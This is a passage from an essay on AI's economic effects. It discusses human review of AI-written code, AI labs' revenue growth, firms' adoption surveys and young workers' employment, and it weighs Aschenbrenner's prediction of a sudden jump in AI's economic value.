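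Human review catches mistakes that automated tests miss. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a physicist who supervised an AI agent writing scientific software. The agent's code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one calculation was physically invalid. The same paper cites research in which AI sped up development at first but left the code permanently more complex, so some of the work AI saves may be offset by later maintenance.

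All of this supports the view that AI's impact waits for unassisted AI, but an AI that could review its own code would not have solved the last problem that Demirer and colleagues found. New apps have become more common in three of the four marketplaces they examined, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. More of the new apps fail to find even a modest audience. Either many are poor or people need time to discover them. If people don't want more apps of a familiar kind, such as to-do lists, removing the human reviewer would only increase the number of unused apps.

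The study can't show the effect on software that companies write for themselves, which may be where much of the benefit lies. If the manufacturer had an AI write a small program to match payments, the program would never appear in an app store. A firm might also use AI to save money by employing fewer engineers, without changing how many releases it puts out.

### Revenue without replacement

AI laboratories are now earning a great deal from products that people supervise. Anthropic's revenue has grown fastest. Willison (2026) collected the company's announced "run-rate" figures, which are typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that it reached about $71 billion at the end of September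 and $81 billion a month later, about nine times its level ten months earlier.

Filings for Anthropic's planned stock market listing give the quarterly results. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion in the three months to September, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, nearly three times as much as the year before, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). (The two companies have historically counted revenue in different ways, so the totals aren't strictly comparable.)

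Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that use AI heavily. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, notes that nearly 12,000 customers each spend more than $100,000 a year and together accounted for 74% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Usage-based billing brought in 80% of revenue in that period. Spending on Claude Code grew as agents took on longer and more complex tasks. Judging by the retention figure in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), customers from a year ago have increased their spending about ninefold.

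These customers have not bought drop-in workers. Users of Claude Code still make most of the decisions about what to do, and Anthropic's staff still find its models weak at managing a week-long task. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, yet the company's headcount grew by about 170% in a year, to roughly 5,300. The hiring was partly a normal response to rising demand, since revenue grew by about 1,200%, but the company with the best access to Claude still wanted many more people.

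Anthropic's $81 billion in annual revenue and OpenAI's roughly $50 billion total about $131 billion, which is less than 1% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimated the world pays for work that people could do remotely. Revenue understates the work done if AI is much cheaper than people. If each dollar of revenue replaced sixteen dollars of wages, as in the earlier example of the monthly close, the two companies' AI would be doing about a tenth of the world's remote-capable work. A ratio that high seems unlikely because much of the spending goes to agents that programmers supervise.

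### Adoption, profits and young workers

Measures of the wider economy have changed much less. In a US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to August 2026 articles by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Larger firms are further along. In *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

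The share of firms reporting an effect stayed at 37%, which suggests that many have bought agents without yet knowing how to profit from them. One would expect this if employees had to check the output and managers had to rearrange the work before firms could profit. But the survey measured only whether a firm saw an effect, so it would miss any growth in the effect at firms that already had one.

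Controlled trials of assistants show better results. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a randomised trial at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in which individual employees with AI did as well as teams without it at solving real product problems. However, a trial can provide a well-chosen task and a working tool, which a company has to find for itself.

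The most disputed evidence concerns young workers. Tawil reports that a November 2025 paper by Stanford researchers found a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and no change in employment among older workers. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", put the gap between these young workers and their peers at 19%.

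One rival explanation is remote work itself. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done on a computer, so they are also the easiest to do from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, so firms whose staff work from home may have become less willing to hire them, whether or not those firms use AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare exposed jobs that moved home with equally exposed jobs that stayed in the office. If young people's job prospects worsened only in the first group, AI would be a poor explanation. Tawil notes that other reputable sources dispute whether AI has affected employment at all.

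If AI is responsible, the pattern fits an AI whose work people still check. Senior staff already review a junior employee's work, so an AI that needs the same review can take the junior's place without being trusted any more than the junior was. A finance manager who used to correct a trainee's accounts can correct an AI's. But an experienced bookkeeper is paid partly because nobody has to check everything she does. On this view, entry-level jobs are exposed well before AI can work alone, and firms may later find that they have trained nobody to check the AI's work.

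Tawil gives an older example of supervised machines replacing people. A shop replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one employee to oversee them. The employee still has to step in, for instance when a customer can't find a barcode, but three of the four jobs are gone. Whether employment falls overall depends on how much more customers buy once the service gets cheaper, and automatic checkouts don't lead people to buy many more groceries.

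### Testing Aschenbrenner's jump

Aschenbrenner predicted that firms would struggle to integrate AI until drop-in workers arrived, so AI's economic value might then jump. In the same essay, he extended the growth of 2024 and estimated that a big technology company such as Google or Microsoft would be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. He imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million subscribers paying $100 a month for an AI add-on. He added in a note that revenue might come more slowly if firms found chatbots hard to integrate.

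Anthropic's revenue run rate was $47 billion in May 2026 and $81 billion by the end of October, though it was not one of the companies he had in mind. The revenue came mainly from thousands of firms paying for usage, and much less from a flat monthly fee on hundreds of millions of office workers.

This record can be read as evidence against his view. Very large revenue came before drop-in workers, from models that people manage and check. His description of the weaker models also looks wrong for programming, where firms adopted them within months. Customers also switch models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter came from models less than six months old, so a firm that builds its workflow around one model apparently doesn't need to rebuild it for the next.

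A defender of Aschenbrenner could reply that coding agents are not the chatbots he was describing. They use the programmer's own tools and files, as he said an AI colleague would, and revenue grew rapidly as they improved. This is a fair reply, and it supports the core of his argument, that value rises as AI becomes easier to integrate. But on this account the gains come gradually, with each improvement in the agents, and don't depend on an AI that can do somebody's whole job. Programming was also an unusually easy place to start, because code already has automated tests and a system for reviewing changes, while most firms have nothing similar for their accounts.

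On the other reading, the jump in economic impact is still to come. Most firms don't use AI much, the share reporting an effect on profit hasn't changed, and the AI laboratories' revenue is tiny compared with the world's wages for office work. If the need to integrate AI is holding these firms back, a worker that needs no integration could release a great deal of value at once. But the same facts fit the view that all technologies spread slowly, including drop-in workers. Firms may instead be held back by liability, habit or a shortage of problems that more office work would solve.

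The latest revenue figures give little sign that a jump has begun. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, even though its models kept improving. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's run rate was no higher at the end of November than it had been two months earlier, soon after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Price cuts explain some of the slowdown, since they made revenue grow more slowly than customers' use of AI. But Anthropic estimated that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off its growth between the second and third quarters, which is only about a tenth of the $5.4 billion by which revenue rose.

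Firms that have done nothing to prepare for AI would test Aschenbrenner's claim. If he is right, a manufacturer that never changed how it closes its monthly accounts should be able to hire an AI bookkeeper and catch up within months with a rival that spent two years reorganising around weaker models. If the rival stays ahead, integration was necessary, and the manufacturer will have lost two years by waiting for a drop-in worker.
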